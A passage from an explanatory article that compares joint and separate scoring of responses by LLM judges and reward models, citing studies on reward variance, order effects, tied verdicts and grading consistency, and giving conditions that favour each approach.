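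They then used each kind of Molmo2-4B reward model to train another model with GRPO. Training with the joint reward model raised the trained model's win rate on open-ended image questions from 54.6 to 60.2 percent, and training with the separate one raised it to 55.8 percent. For four responses to a video, joint scoring was also up to 3.9 times as fast, because the reward model processed the video only once.

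The two versions also used different training losses, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Because the model reads from left to right, only its score for the last response can depend on all the others. Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses during training to prevent position bias, but their main results don't show how often reordering the responses changes the preferred one.

*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tested whether rewards are more repeatable when a model ranks eight responses together than when it scores each one separately. Over four runs on 500 prompts, the average variance of the rewards was 0.016 with joint ranking and 0.026 with separate scoring. The two methods turn judgements into rewards differently, so the lower variance may partly come from rewards that are closer together rather than from a steadier judge. The test also kept the responses in each group the same,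 so it doesn't show what happens when the group changes.

Joint scoring can also go wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) scores several chains of reasoning together because previous studies found joint judgements more reliable, but reports a failure caused by the model learning from earlier chains in the prompt.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that a shared prompt can blur distinctions between responses. They had models check one response against a list of criteria, either one criterion per call or all in one call. Using one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and increased the share of responses with tied rewards in seven of eight. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more lenient, especially on criteria in the first part of the list, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. The experiment batched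 criteria, not candidates, so it doesn't contradict the gains from comparing responses, but it does show that a shared prompt doesn't reliably spread out bunched scores. Replacing yes/no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight settings.

### Is the single-item verdict the right one?

Switching from batches to separate prompts will change many verdicts. In Xie and Alanwar's study, even the majority verdict across fifteen batches differed from the single-item verdict for 8.4 to 17.8 percent of comments and student answers, depending on the model and task.

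According to the human labels, many of these differences are corrections rather than errors caused by batching. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the batch majority was right on more than half of the disputed items, and in one of those four it was right on 83 percent.

The single-item prompt also agrees with the majority verdict of several batches about as often as one more batch does. Xie and Alanwar adjusted the thresholds so that every set-up passed the same number of items, then compared verdicts with the majority of thirteen batches. The single-item verdict differed from this majority for 10.4 percent of items on average, compared with 11.0 percent for one further batch. Rewording the single-item prompt changed its disagreement with the fifteen-batch majority by between −4.5 and +1.7 percentage points.

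A prompt with one item is still a context that affects the judgment, but it has the advantage of being the same for everyone. If Ben and another student hand in identical answers, they get the same grade, apart from noise, and a teacher can check a disputed grade without reconstructing the batch. If the grader is too strict when it judges answers alone, one change to the pass mark affects all students equally.

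The drawback of judging each item alone is that the mistakes are also consistent. A model that misreads a certain phrasing will mark down every student who uses it, and running it again won't reveal the problem. A teacher still has to compare a sample of the grades with grades given by people.

### Conditions that favour each choice

Separate prompts are better when each item has to meet a fixed standard and the outcome matters to the person behind it, as with exam answers, content moderation or a pass mark for job applicants. Comparison adds no relevant information here, and another person's text can distort the judgment. The case for separate prompts is stronger if people have a reason to manipulate the result. The extra cost is small when the prompts share a long cached prefix or the items are long. If the developer can modify and train the model, a masked model can judge the items just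 as independently in one pass.

Joint scoring is better when the task is to choose among the items, or when one item supplies information needed to judge another. Examples include selecting passages for a question that combines several documents, picking the best of several solutions to a maths problem, and ranking responses for GRPO. The developer then needs to handle order effects, for example through averaging or order-consistency training. Frohmann and colleagues also mention SetRank, a 2020 ranker that processes candidates as a set. Its scores don't depend on the candidates' order, but they can change when the set changes.

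For ordinary passage relevance, joint and separate scoring differ little in quality. Joint scoring is faster, while separate scoring gives scores stable enough to use with a threshold. For easy tasks such as sorting clearly positive and negative reviews, scoring in batches may be good enough, particularly if the instructions are too short for the provider to cache.

A developer who isn't sure which case applies can grade a few hundred items one at a time, then grade them twice in batches, assigning items to batches at random each time. The share of decisions that differ between the two batched runs shows how much the batch matters, without any human labels. Finding out which method is more accurate does require labels, but only for the items on which the methods disagree, since the rest count equally for both.
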